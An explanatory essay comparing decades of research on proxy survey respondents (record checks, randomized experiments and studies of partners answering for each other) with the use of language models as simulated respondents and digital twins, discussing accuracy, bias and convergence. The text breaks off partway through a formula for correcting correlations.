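# What research on proxy survey respondents implies for language models that speak for groups

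## What a proxy report is and why a language model's answer resembles one

A proxy report is an answer to a survey question that one person gives about another. For example, a mother tells an interviewer how many hours her son worked last week, or a husband reports whether his wife has trouble climbing stairs. The person the answer is about is the target, and a target's own answer is a self-report. Researchers have compared proxy reports with self-reports since the 1950s, because much of what governments know about work, income and health comes from people who answered for somebody else.

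Researchers now also use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer survey questions on people's behalf. They describe a person or group to the model, ask it a survey question, and treat the output as an estimate of what that person or group would have answered. Practitioners call the results "synthetic" or "silicon" samples and rarely call them proxy reports, but the two are similar enough that the older research on proxy reports is worth consulting.

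### Why survey organisations accept proxies

The most obvious reason surveys accept proxy reports is to save money. An interviewer who finds one adult at home and asks about the whole household avoids return visits, and *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies* (Katz, Luck and Fulton, 2022) lists lower cost and faster data collection as the advantages. Surveys also use proxies when they cannot reach someone. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains that interviewers for its Labour Force Survey try to speak to every adult in a sampled household, but the fieldwork timetable is tight, so they accept information about anyone they cannot reach from another responsible adult who lives there.

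Some targets, such as newborns and infants, cannot answer for themselves. Genuneit, in *How to Deal with Proxy-Reports*, describes parents' answers as customary in research on children's health. Among adults, Lee, Mathiowetz and Tourangeau (2004), in *Perceptions of disability*, point to people who are unable or unwilling to take part, and about whom a survey without proxies would collect no information.

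Proxies now supply around 40% of the UK Labour Force Survey's observations on people of working age, up from about 35% before the pandemic, according to Martin and Baumberg Geiger's *What do Labour Force Survey proxy responses tell us* (July 2026). For people aged 16 to 24 the figure is above 75%, so most of what the survey shows about them is what their parents or guardians believe. The United States bases its unemployment rate on the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households in which one person generally responds for all eligible members, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Census Bureau also accepts proxy answers in its Survey of Income and Program Participation, which covers government benefits, and its researchers checked those answers against official records in *Proxy Reports* (2010).

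### Convergence, accuracy and two kinds of error

Convergence is agreement between a proxy report and a self-report. Accuracy is agreement between either report and an independent record of the fact, such as a record of benefit payments. If a man and his partner share the same mistaken belief about his pension, their reports will converge but both will be inaccurate.

Katz and colleagues measured convergence as a match rate. They interviewed two members of each household and counted how often the two gave the same answer about one of them. The rate depends a good deal on what counts as a match. On scale questions about volunteering and civic life, exact match rates ranged from 23% to 55%, rising to 54% to 87% when the researchers also counted answers one scale point apart. Match rates were higher still on yes/no questions, but a proxy who guesses at random on those will match about half the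 time.

There is usually no record to check opinions against. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, contrasts the count of ballots for a candidate, a hard quantity, with the percentage of likely voters who would vote for that candidate today, which he calls much less real. An election forecast can therefore be accurate in the strict sense, but for most of what pollsters ask, the target's own answer has to serve as the standard, and researchers can measure only convergence.

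Even convergence is hard to judge when the proxies and the self-respondents describe different people, as they do in most published survey data. According to *About the Labour Force Survey (LFS)*, a guide from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, proxies reported work-related illness in 3.6% of interviews in 2004/05, against 5.3% for people who answered for themselves. The proxies may have missed illnesses, but healthy workers are also more likely to be out when the interviewer calls. If that explains the gap, the proxies' lower figure is correct for the people they described.

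Comparing whole surveys is even riskier. In May 2020, the CPS estimate of people who had gone without needed medical care because of the pandemic was 6.2%, while the estimate from the Household Pulse Survey, which takes only self-reports, was 32.8%. Allard and Polivka (2024), in *Current Population Survey*, name proxy response as one of many possible causes, along with question wording, the use of telephone versus web interviews, and the Household Pulse Survey's response rate of 1.2%. The gap therefore can't show how much of the error came from proxies.

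Survey error consists of bias and random error. Bias is the average error researchers would get if they ran the same survey many times. Random error is the variation around that average, and it shrinks as the number of independent answers grows.

Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 50 would answer yes to a question and 50 would answer no. A proxy answers for each person and gets 20 wrong on each side. The proxy then reports 50 yes answers, 30 from people who would say yes and 20 from people who would say no. That total is correct, but only 60 of the 100 individual answers are, compared with about 50 from tossing a coin.

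This cancellation is fragile. Write *p* for the true share of yes-sayers, *m* for the share of them whom the proxy misses, and *f* for the share of no-sayers whom the proxy wrongly counts as yes. The reported share is then *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the bias is (1 − *p*)*f* − *pm*. In the example *p* is 0.5 while *m* and *f* are both 0.4, so the two terms cancel. They stop cancelling if the errors fall on one side, or if the same proxy, no worse than before, turns to a question on which people are less evenly divided:

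| Case | True yes | Yes-sayers missed | No-sayers counted as yes | Reported yes | Individuals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, errors on both sides | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Even split, errors on one side | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Lopsided split, error rates of 0.4 as in the first case | 80 | 32 | 8 | 56 | 60 |

The proxy that is right about 80 individuals gets the total wrong by 20, while the proxy that is right about 60 gets the total exactly right. A doctor deciding about one patient would prefer the first proxy and a pollster would prefer the second, so whether a proxy is good enough depends on what it is used for.

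An exact total can also hide errors about subgroups. Suppose that half of the 100 people are under 40 and that half of each age group would say yes. If the 20 people wrongly reported as saying no are all young and the 20 wrongly reported as saying yes are all old, the total is still 50, but reported support is 10% among the young and 90% among the old. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, part of a Pew Research Center report, found that respondents simulated by language models tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups.

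### Three ways a model stands in for people

The most common method starts from a profile, a list of facts about the target such as age, gender and education. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researcher gives the model the profile, shows it the question or experimental scenario, and asks how this type of person would respond. A model answering this way is a simulated respondent. If the researcher repeats the step for a thousand profiles, in the proportions of the real population, the tally looks like a poll. The goal is to reproduce the spread of answers in the group, so no simulated respondent has to match a real individual.

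A digital twin does have to match a particular person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines it as a language model combined with rich information about one person, such as earlier survey answers or an interview transcript, to mimic how that person behaves. Hullman and colleagues recount a test by Park and colleagues, who built simulations of about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews and compared them with the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The simulations reproduced those answers 85% as well as the people did when they retook the survey two weeks later. That is a strong result, but the share of answers matched was lower than 85%, because people don't repeat all their own answers. For someone who repeats 80 answers out of 100, a twin at that level would match 68.

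Researchers can also ask one model to speak for a whole group instead of for individuals. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a survey of 20 practitioners who sort through computer security alarms. Only the group's percentages were available, so the researchers told each model to generate a population of 20 whose combined answers would resemble the real group's. They ran each model ten times. Because they had no individual answers, they could compare only the totals.

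### What people use the answers for

The idea became popular after Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 demographic descriptions of Americans in 2023 and collected its answers to political questions. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits them with showing that such prompts can reproduce aggregate patterns in US political surveys, and with launching the "silicon sample". The organisers of the ESRA conference session *LLM-generated responses (synthetic respondents) and social science research* (2025) counted at least 60 papers between October 2022 and July 2024. In October 2026, Recht described hundreds of papers and several sought-after start-ups.

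The most developed use is in research, where some social scientists replace participants with model answers, particularly for small or hard-to-reach groups, and others use the answers only to choose which study to run on real people. Results in experiments are mixed. Hullman and colleagues cite work by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies, in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model.

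Companies are interested instead in preference elicitation, which means finding out what people want so that someone can act on it. Hullman and colleagues cite Brand and colleagues as an example, who varied a product's price and found that a GPT model's answers gave realistic estimates of what buyers would pay.

Governments can also use simulated publics when they consult on policy, but a correct answer may not be enough there. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* includes the argument that legitimacy in many policy contexts comes from giving a voice to the people a decision affects most, and predicting their views does not give them one. Human proxies face the same objection. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked transgender people how they would feel about a household member reporting their gender identity in the Current Population Survey, three of four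 focus groups initially reacted negatively. Participants doubted that the answers would be accurate, and some thought it inappropriate for another person to answer for them.

### How far the likeness goes

Both kinds of proxy infer an answer from information about the target. When Katz and colleagues asked household proxies how they had reached their answers, some had watched the other person's behaviour and others had guessed. Lee and colleagues note that proxies generally have less information than the target does, and draw on different information. A simulated respondent is in a similar position, because the model has a few facts from the profile and must infer the rest from what it learned in training about people of that description. Either proxy is likely to do well when the available facts settle the answer, and otherwise to fall back on a general idea of what such people are like.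 ESRA's organisers list several concerns about models, including stereotypes from the training data and too little variation between answers. Answers from a badly informed relative would raise roughly the same concerns.

Hardly anyone seems to have compared language models' answers to proxy reports in print. Hullman and colleagues describe model answers as a possible "proxy" for human ones, but they mean any substitute measure, and ESRA's call for papers does not mention proxy reporting. A paper that applies the household research to language models may well exist, but there is no established literature, so findings about human proxies give only hypotheses about models, which still need testing.

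Such a hypothesis might fail because a model does not live with the target. Katz and colleagues found some of their highest match rates on the use of email and text messages, which people who live together can observe, and a rate below 50% on looking up health records online, which they mostly cannot. A model observes neither activity. It was trained instead on text by and about enormous numbers of people, including things that some of them would write under a pseudonym and never tell their families. Its answers might therefore be more accurate than a spouse's about how common a private habit is, but much less accurate about whether this particular person has it.

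A language model may predict survey answers without reasoning about people. Someone who agrees with one survey statement will tend to agree with another that means nearly the same, and a program can use this pattern without knowing anything else about the person. *LLMs as survey respondents* (October 2026) compares three language models with two simple baselines that use only the similarity in meaning between questions. On one of the data sets, the baselines matched the language models when 20% of the responses were already known. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), which checked 18 models against a large US election survey, also found reasons to doubt the reasoning behind the models' answers, along with severe sensitivity to the wording of the prompt. Wording affects human respondents too, so that sensitivity alone does not distinguish models from people.

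The last difference is that a single model supplies every answer, whereas in a labour force survey thousands of proxies each answer for one or two people. Where the proxies' errors are independent, the random part of them largely averages out. If the model's answers are wrong for one kind of person, they will tend to be wrong in the same way for everyone of that kind, so adding more simulated respondents mostly repeats the error. A stronger model may not fix this. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from a firm that sells surveys of real people, Morris, Leff and Enns tried more data and bigger models and found that neither helped.

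## Checks against official records and random assignment of proxies

The error that proxies add to a survey is hard to measure because researchers rarely know the true answers, and because people who get a proxy differ from people who answer for themselves. A few studies have overcome the first problem by checking answers against official records, and a few have overcome the second by randomly assigning whether a person or their proxy answers.

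### Why a simple comparison misleads

Jeffrey Moore of the US Census Bureau reviewed the research on proxies in 1988 and concluded that the common belief that they give worse answers than people reporting on themselves was at best unproven. Moore argues again in *Proxy Reports* that many studies had the same flaw as the comparison of British figures on work-related illness. The answers may have differed only because the people described by proxies were different from the people who answered for themselves.

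Statistical adjustment removes only part of the problem. Suppose a researcher compares average earnings in the two groups. The gap between them has three parts:

gap = difference in known characteristics + difference in unknown characteristics + difference in reporting

The researcher wants to isolate the last part, but adjusting for education or age accounts only for recorded characteristics. Something unrecorded, such as ambition or a run of bad luck, may affect both a man's pay and his willingness to talk to an interviewer.

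Hill (1987), in *Response Errors in Labor Surveys*, tried to separate the effect of who reports from differences between the men being reported on, using the December 1983 earnings of 3,848 working men in the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP). Average earnings were almost identical whether the man or a proxy had reported them. But the self-reporters were better educated, which should have made their average about $100 a month higher. Once Hill modelled both the known and the unknown differences between the two groups, self-reports were about $409 a month lower than proxy reports. The men may have recalled their take-home pay while proxies divided an annual salary by twelve. If so, the proxy reports were closer to the gross earnings that the survey was meant to measure.

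That estimate is fragile because the variables for self-reporting and selection had a correlation of 0.96, so the model could barely separate their effects, and the result disappeared when Hill added hours of work. Hill wrote that a definitive answer about which reports were better would need both random assignment and outside records. Moore lacked random assignment, and the labour survey experiments described below lacked outside records.

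### What the benefit records showed

Moore's record check covered about 5,000 SIPP households in Florida, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. It used the first two rounds, or waves, of the panel that began in October 1983. Each interview asked about the previous four months, and proxies gave about a third of the survey's interviews. The Census Bureau used details such as name, address, date of birth and social security number to match household members to the records of eight benefit programmes. Four were state programmes, including food stamps and Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a form of cash welfare. The other four were federal, and social security was the largest.

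The agencies supplied records of everyone who had received a benefit, so Moore could check the people who said no as well as those who said yes. A study that looks up only the people who report a benefit will catch false claims, but it can never find a recipient who failed to mention one. With both kinds of answer, every report falls into one of four cells:

| | Records show the benefit | Records show no benefit |
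|---|---|---|
| Respondent reports the benefit | *a* | *b* |
| Respondent reports no benefit | *c* | *d* |

The underreporting rate is *c*/(*a* + *c*), the share of true receipt that the respondent missed. The overreporting rate is *b*/(*b* + *d*), the share of true non-receipt that the respondent wrongly reported as receipt. Moore also calculated the share of all answers that were wrong, (*b* + *c*) divided by the number of people. These are the results from the first wave for three of the programmes:

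| Programme and respondent | People who received it in the period | Underreporting | Overreporting | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC, self | 94 of 3,541 | 46.8% | 0.23% | 1.19% |
| AFDC, proxy | 22 of 1,671 | 77.3% | 0.18% | 0.91% |
| Food stamps, self | 184 of 3,541 | 25.3% | 0.55% | 1.40% |
| Food stamps, proxy | 36 of 1,671 | 36.1% | 0.39% | 0.93% |
| Social security, self | 1,230 of 5,140 | 5.6% | 1.80% | 2.50% |
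| Social security, proxy | 238 of 2,410 | 9.9% | 0.94% | 1.71% |

Proxies missed far more AFDC receipt than self-reporters did, though the proxy figure is based on only 22 people. AFDC was the only programme for which the gap was statistically significant in both waves. Proxies missed more than self-reporters in both waves for six of the eight programmes. For Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with low incomes who are old or disabled, self-reporters missed slightly more.

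Self-reporters still made more errors overall, as the last column shows, mainly because more of them received benefits. They made more errors in both waves for six of the eight programmes. Both kinds of respondent are much more likely to answer wrongly when the true answer is yes. If the people whom proxies described had received AFDC as often as the self-reporters did, proxies with the same error rates would have given roughly twice as many wrong answers as they actually did, and more than the self-reporters gave. For social security, self-reporters also made more errors because they were more likely to claim a benefit that the records did not show.

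Moore examined conditions that should be especially hard for proxies, including having to remember four months back instead of one and living in a household of three or more people, where a proxy may have to answer for several others. Neither condition made proxies consistently worse relative to self-reporters, although some of the groups were very small.

Moore was struck more by how badly both self-reporters and proxies did than by any gap between them. Self-reporters missed nearly half of AFDC receipt. Both groups were even worse at reporting changes from one month to the next. Within an interview period, people reporting their own workers' compensation did best, but even they failed to report 52.6% of the times when payments had started or stopped. Excluding proxies would therefore have left most of the survey's error in place.

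Moore tentatively suggested that neither self-reporters nor proxies were searching their memories very hard. Interviews with SIPP respondents suggested that people estimated from fragments of knowledge and rough rules. If self-reporters do not use what they know, knowing more gives them little advantage. Biggs (1992), in *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality*, also suggests, though he considers it less plausible, that the person being described is sometimes in the room and tells the proxy what to say.

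The small gap may not generalise. Moore's four states were chosen for convenience, and the figures for state programmes exclude New York because of doubts about its records. *Are You Being Asked?* (Kilic, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tamborini and Kim later compared SIPP with federal tax records and found that proxies significantly underreported the earnings of single working women. Moore also could not say what would happen if interviewers insisted on self-reports. The people who get proxies might make the same mistakes themselves if their benefit histories are harder to report.

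### Experiments that chose the respondent at random

Random assignment is a more direct way to answer that last question. If researchers choose at random which households use proxies, the two groups should be alike on average in both known and unknown characteristics, and any gap between their answers comes from the use of proxies.

In an early American experiment, recounted by Biggs, the programme that developed SIPP randomly assigned half the households to a strict self-response rule and half to the usual rule, which allowed proxies. The strict rule raised data collection costs by 4% to 6% and produced fewer completed interviews. Respondents under it used written records more and rounded their incomes less, which suggests that they took more care, but nobody checked whether their figures were right.

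The best-known experiment on proxies in a labour survey took place in Tanzania. *Do labor statistics depend on how and to whom the questions are asked?* (Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues, 2011) randomised both the questionnaire and the respondent across 1,344 households in seven districts. Some households received a short set of questions about work and others a detailed set, and within each version either people answered for themselves or a proxy answered for them. The researchers also picked the proxy at random from household members aged 15 or over.

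Using proxies substantially lowered reported employment for men, mostly because the proxies left out farm work, but made no difference for women. The shortfall was smaller when the proxy was the man's spouse or had some schooling. An earlier version by Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues (2010), also called *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked*, had instead emphasised the age difference between proxy and target and found education less important. The drop in men's reported employment appears in both versions, so it is better supported than any account of which proxies cause it.

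The same experiment included children aged 10 to 15. Dillon, Bardasi and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Variation in Child Labor Statistics*, found no significant difference between proxy reports and the children's own, but the choice of questionnaire clearly affected how many children counted as working. They expected little concealment because child labour carried no particular stigma in the area they studied. But in a separate experiment among 1,200 coffee-growing households in Ethiopia, which Kilic and colleagues summarise, proxies significantly underreported girls' work.

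World Bank researchers later tested a stricter interviewing rule in El Salvador. In *Closing the Gaps*, Contreras, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,008 households to one of three procedures. In one group, interviewers made up to five attempts to reach each selected person and accepted no proxies. In the control group, they accepted proxies for people who were unavailable. In the third group, they also accepted proxies, but respondents first went through a list of common work activities.

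Insisting on self-reports had no significant effect on average employment. Among men, though, it narrowed the reported gap between young and older men by 13.9 percentage points for employment and by 12.3 points for work more broadly defined to include producing things for one's own use. A government that looked only at the national average would have seen no problem with proxies, even though its figures for young men could have been quite inaccurate. This design tends to understate the effect of an individual proxy answer, because many people in the control group answered for themselves anyway.

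The list of activities raised the share of women who reported working by 8.1 percentage points, more than the ban on proxies did. Contreras and colleagues also found signs that educated proxies may widen the gap between men and women by applying a stricter definition of employment, whereas in Tanzania schooling had made proxies better.

Evidence beyond these experiments adds to the uncertainty about whose work proxies miss. In *What did they say?*, Abraham, Anjum and colleagues (2024) asked husbands and wives in rural India about themselves and each other. Husbands' reports put women's employment six points lower than the women's own, while wives' reports about men made no significant difference, the reverse of the Tanzanian pattern. Abraham and colleagues attribute the gap to gender norms and to what spouses don't know about each other's marginal work. They also cite a study from Ghana in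 which wives were more reliable than their husbands about work the husbands might have been embarrassed to admit. In Malawi, Kilic and colleagues compared two national surveys and found that the one that allowed proxies showed 3.6 points fewer women running a household business, a relative fall of about 45%. The surveys also differed in other ways, including whether interviews took place in private.

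Proxies mostly seem to miss work that is informal, occasional or easy not to think of as a job. The people who do such work differ from place to place, so these results don't suggest a single "proxy effect". This is still an interpretation. Dillon and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show which method is best, and a higher employment figure is more accurate only if people really did the extra work.

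### What this predicts about language models

A language model is easier to test than a human proxy in one respect. It can answer for everyone in a survey, including people who have already answered for themselves, so researchers can compare the two reports about each person. Such a test can avoid the selection problem that Moore identified, but it does not show whether either report is true. The selection problem also returns when someone uses the model to replace people who never answered.

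The first prediction is that a model that matches self-reports will reproduce their errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people receive AFDC. At the error rates of Moore's self-reporters, about 11 of the 20 would report it, as would about 2 of the other 980, for a total of 13. A model that matched every answer would have perfect convergence but undercount the caseload by more than a third. A second model that gave the correct total of 20, perhaps because it had learned from official statistics, would appear to overestimate by about half when judged against the self-reports.

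A high share of correct answers doesn't show that a model can identify recipients. A model that said no for all 1,000 people would be correct for 980 of them but miss every recipient. For uncommon behaviour, researchers need the two error rates separately, as in Moore's table.

Much of the evidence for simulated respondents cannot test this prediction because it compares the simulations with self-reports. Park and colleagues scored their simulations against people's answers to the General Social Survey, and Shor and colleagues used an election survey. A good score on either shows that a model can predict what people tell interviewers. That may be enough for research on opinions, but not for questions about voting, income or use of services, where there is a fact independent of the answer.

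Elections provide a better standard, but the ballot is secret, so researchers can only check a model's predictions against vote totals. Nobody can fill in the four cells of Moore's table for individual votes, and a correct forecast may still contain large errors that cancel out. Turnout is more promising in the United States, where officials keep records of who voted. A researcher could compare the model's prediction for a person with that person's own claim to have voted and with the official record. If the prediction matched the claim when the record contradicted it, that would be direct evidence of inherited error.

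A model trained after an election may have the result in its training data, so a fair test needs a prediction fixed before the count. The US midterms of November 2026 offered hundreds of contests for such a test, though they are not independent trials if a single model predicts them all. A forecast also has to beat a simple baseline, because repeating the previous result predicts most seats correctly. If the model has access to current polls, its accuracy may come from the real people who answered them.

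The second prediction concerns groups that researchers cannot reach. Checking a model against survey respondents does not show whether it is accurate for people who don't respond. In Hill's estimates, men who earned more than their education, experience and race would predict were also more likely to respond for themselves. A model fitted to their answers could therefore overestimate the pay of men with the same profile who had not responded, even if the profile was accurate. Collecting more answers from the same sort of respondent would not correct the error.

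Official records include people whom surveys miss, because a benefit agency lists its recipients whether or not they speak to interviewers. Even so, Moore had to leave out about 350 adults who refused to give a social security number and about 500 others with incomplete data, some of whom had moved, died or refused to take part. Vote counts include the ballots of people who never answer a poll, and results from small districts could reveal a model's errors about places where few people respond to surveys. But these results would not show which residents the model was wrong about, or what the people who didn't vote wanted.

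## Paired studies that set a person's own answer beside the proxy's

Official records cover benefits, earnings and turnout, but not how often people eat out or what they think of labour unions. To study proxies on questions like these, researchers interview both members of a pair, asking each about themselves and about the other. They can then compare each person's own answers with the proxy's. Most of these studies measure only convergence between the two, but they can show which relationships make for good proxies.

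### What partners know about each other

Sudman and colleagues interviewed 200 pairs of partners who lived together in Champaign County, Illinois. Schwarz and Wellens (1994), in *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, a report for the US Census Bureau, give the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the proxy reports predict the self-reports perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help predict them. Correlation ignores errors that are the same for everyone. If every wife said her husband drank two fewer beers than he said he did, the correlation would still be 1. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so a correlation of 0.49 means that the proxy reports predict about a quarter of the variation in self-reports.

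| What the partners reported | Telephone, more | Telephone, less | Face to face, more | Face to face, less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, by how much they discussed it | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes, by how much they discussed them | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Behaviour, by how much they did it together | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Proxy and self-reports agreed only slightly more when partners often discussed a topic, with correlations about 0.1 higher. Shared activities made more difference, especially in the face-to-face interviews. For lunches out, the correlation was 0.87 among partners who took part together more and 0.03 among those who did so less. But correlations for single items are erratic. Among pairs who often discussed income, the correlation was 0.88 by telephone and 0.24 face to face, so the averages are more reliable.

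These figures don't prove that talking or taking part makes someone a better proxy. Couples may discuss the things that are easiest to report anyway. A couple who always eat out together may also agree on a wrong number.

In *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies*, Bickart, Phillips and colleagues dealt with both problems in an experiment with 90 couples. Each partner spent 20 minutes alone at a computer, looking through hotels, restaurants and activities for a holiday the couple might win, while the software logged every option they opened. The researchers then randomly assigned each couple either five or ten minutes to plan the holiday together. Finally, each person reported how many options they and their partner had each looked at.

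People had looked at about 27 options on average, and their partners put the number at about 26. The partners were much less accurate about individuals. Their reports correlated with the computer log at only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for self-reports. A longer discussion led people to report higher numbers for their partners. The correlation was also higher after a longer discussion (0.38 compared with 0.22), but that difference was not statistically significant. Question wording mattered more, with a correlation of 0.49 when the researchers asked for a count and 0.17 when they asked for an estimate.

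In a second experiment, 40 pairs of student roommates kept diaries of everyday behaviour, such as snacking and checking email, for a week. For every behaviour, self-reports were closer to the diaries than roommates' reports were. Roommates who spent more time together gave better estimates of each other's typical week. But how often someone had seen their roommate do a particular thing made no detectable difference to accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the Illinois study, where taking part had a large effect.

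Errors about individuals may not matter much for a national survey. The 2008 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts chose at random which member of a couple to interview and asked that person about both. Partners supplied 5,926 of its 18,444 reports. Triplett (2010), in *Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?*, found that leaving out the partners' reports changed the estimated share of Americans who had been to a jazz performance from 7.8% to 7.9%, and the share who had read a book from 54.3% to 55.6%.

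Because partners supplied only about a third of the reports, the gap between partner reports and self-reports must be roughly three times the change in the total. For reading books, the gap is about four percentage points, ignoring the survey's weighting. A partner may not notice someone reading, but, as Triplett points out, people may also exaggerate how much they read, in which case the partner's report is more accurate.

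### When one's own preference is a good guess

Someone who doesn't know what their partner likes can start from their own preferences, which is called projection. Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale (1986) asked husbands and wives to predict each other's preferences for new products. Almost half would have predicted better by giving their own preference, so any adjustments they made had worsened their predictions.

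Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) report in *Older but not wiser* that the predictions in that study correlated with the spouses' actual preferences at 0.27. They also cite Hoch (1987), who found that people's predictions about attitudes, interests and purchases correlated with the truth at 0.51 for their own spouse but at only 0.08 for the average American consumer.

Whether projection helps depends on how alike the two people are. Suppose a group's answers to a question have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let *r* be the correlation between partners' own answers. Someone who uses their own answer as the guess for their partner has an average squared error of 2 − 2*r*. Always guessing the group's average gives an error of 1, so using one's own answer is better only if *r* is above 0.5.

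The best simple method is to multiply one's own answer by *r*, which moves it towards the average and gives an error of 1 − *r*². If *r* is 0.3, the error is 1.4 for repeating one's own answer, 1 for guessing the average, and 0.91 for the scaled-down answer. But the last two methods require knowing the group's average, and Hoch's result for the average American suggests that people often don't know it. In that case, their own preference may be the best evidence they have.

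Scheibehenne and colleagues compared 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about 41 years. Each person rated 118 dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale and then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly unusual items so that nobody could answer by remembering what their partner had said about them. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

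The younger couples predicted 42.2% of each other's ratings correctly, and the older couples, who had been together for four decades, predicted 36.5%. If they had just repeated their own ratings, the younger couples would have been right 34.6% of the time and the older couples 34.3%. The older couples' predictions were only about two percentage points more accurate than their own ratings would have been.

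Nearly all of the difference between the two groups came from items on which the partners disagreed. On those items, the older people predicted that their partner's rating would match their own 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the younger people. The older people's predictions were right 26% of the time, barely better than chance. Both groups believed they had got about 62% of all the ratings right. Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that long-standing partners overestimate how alike they are. But the older couples also belonged to a different generation, and there were only 20 of them, so the length of the relationship may not be the cause.

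### Opinions among friends

A high match rate doesn't show that a proxy knows the target's views. Among like-minded friends, a person who attributes their own opinions to everyone will usually be right. Jäger (2005), in *Explaining the “Accuracy” of Proxy-Reports on Attitudes towards Immigrants in Germany*, tried to separate knowledge from this kind of projection. The data, 1,693 cases from a 2002 project, contained people's own attitudes, their reports of the attitudes of those they discussed important matters with, and those people's self-reports.

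Jäger measured the difference between the proxy report and the self-report, and also modelled what predicts the proxy report. A simplified version of the model is:

proxy report = *a* + *b* × target's own answer + *c* × proxy's own answer

A large *b* suggests that the proxy knows something about the target, while a large *c* suggests projection. Only pairs in which the proxy and the target disagree help to tell the two apart.

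Jäger found that the quality of proxy reports depended on the relationship between the two people and on the wider network around them. Someone can learn a friend's opinions from mutual friends, a possibility earlier research on proxies had apparently overlooked. Jäger recommends asking proxies about a person's general outlook instead of specific attitudes. A man may know that his friend broadly favours immigration but not what the friend thinks about admitting a particular group.

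The earlier studies that Jäger reviews had mostly found that discussing a subject helped, but had not confirmed that a stronger relationship did. Researchers who asked proxies to think aloud also heard less projection than they had expected. These findings may differ from the results for older couples because a friend may well have mentioned their views on immigration, whereas hardly anyone has told their partner what they think of an unfamiliar kitchen.

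### Digital twins built from interviews

In these studies, what a proxy knew about the person on the topic in question predicted the proxy's accuracy better than how long the two had known each other. If language models are similar, a digital twin based on someone's own account of their life should predict that person's answers much better than a simulated respondent based on age, gender and party.

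Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper updates the study behind the 85% figure for digital twins, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants then took several surveys and repeated them two weeks later.

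The model had to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each participant would. The researchers withheld the participant's own answers to those questions and removed 27 other questions that overlapped with the interview. These are the match rates, which Park and colleagues call accuracy:

| Method | Information used | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | None | 35% |
| Always the commonest answer among participants | Other participants' answers to the question | 59.3% |
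| Simulated respondent | Demographics, including party and ideology | 60.4% |
| Digital twin | Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Digital twin | Interview | 69.4% |
| Conventional statistical model | Demographics, other survey answers, and other participants' answers to the question | 72.6% |
| Digital twin | Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same person two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

Demographics added almost nothing, since the simulated respondents were only about one point better than a rule that gave everyone the most common answer. That rule had the advantage of drawing on the participants' own answers, which a researcher wouldn't have in advance. When the most common answers came from the public 2022 General Social Survey instead, the match rate was 56.3% on 132 shared questions.

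The interview twins closed half of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers, and the combined twins closed two thirds of it. Dividing a score by people's own consistency, as in the 85% figure, makes weak methods look better than they are. Always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on that scale.

Demographics themselves seem to contain too little information. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It reached 75.2% with interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographics.

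The conventional statistical model needed about 840 other people's answers to each question to reach 72.6%. With 200, it reached 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins reached with none. Twins are therefore most useful for a question that nobody has yet put to real people. A researcher who already has survey data on the participants and a few hundred real answers to the question may do as well with older methods.

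Some of the twins' success came from fairly direct evidence. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten, and enough information to infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Twins based on a random fifth of the interview still matched 67.1% of answers.

The extra information didn't help with everything. Participants also played games in which they divided real money or decided whether to trust another player. Within each game, the correlation between the combined twins' choices and participants' own averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between participants' own choices two weeks apart. What people say about their lives apparently reveals little about how they will play such games. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded a company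 that develops simulations of people.

### Correcting for people's inconsistency

A match rate counts an answer one point off on a five-point scale as completely wrong, so Park and colleagues also report correlations. On questions with ordered answers, the combined twins' answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.64, or 0.74 after correcting for unreliability.

The correction is needed because participants' own first and second answers to these questions correlated at only 0.76. Some of the variation in their answers is therefore noise, which lowers the correlation with any prediction, however good. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

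corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of people's answers × reliability of twins' answers)

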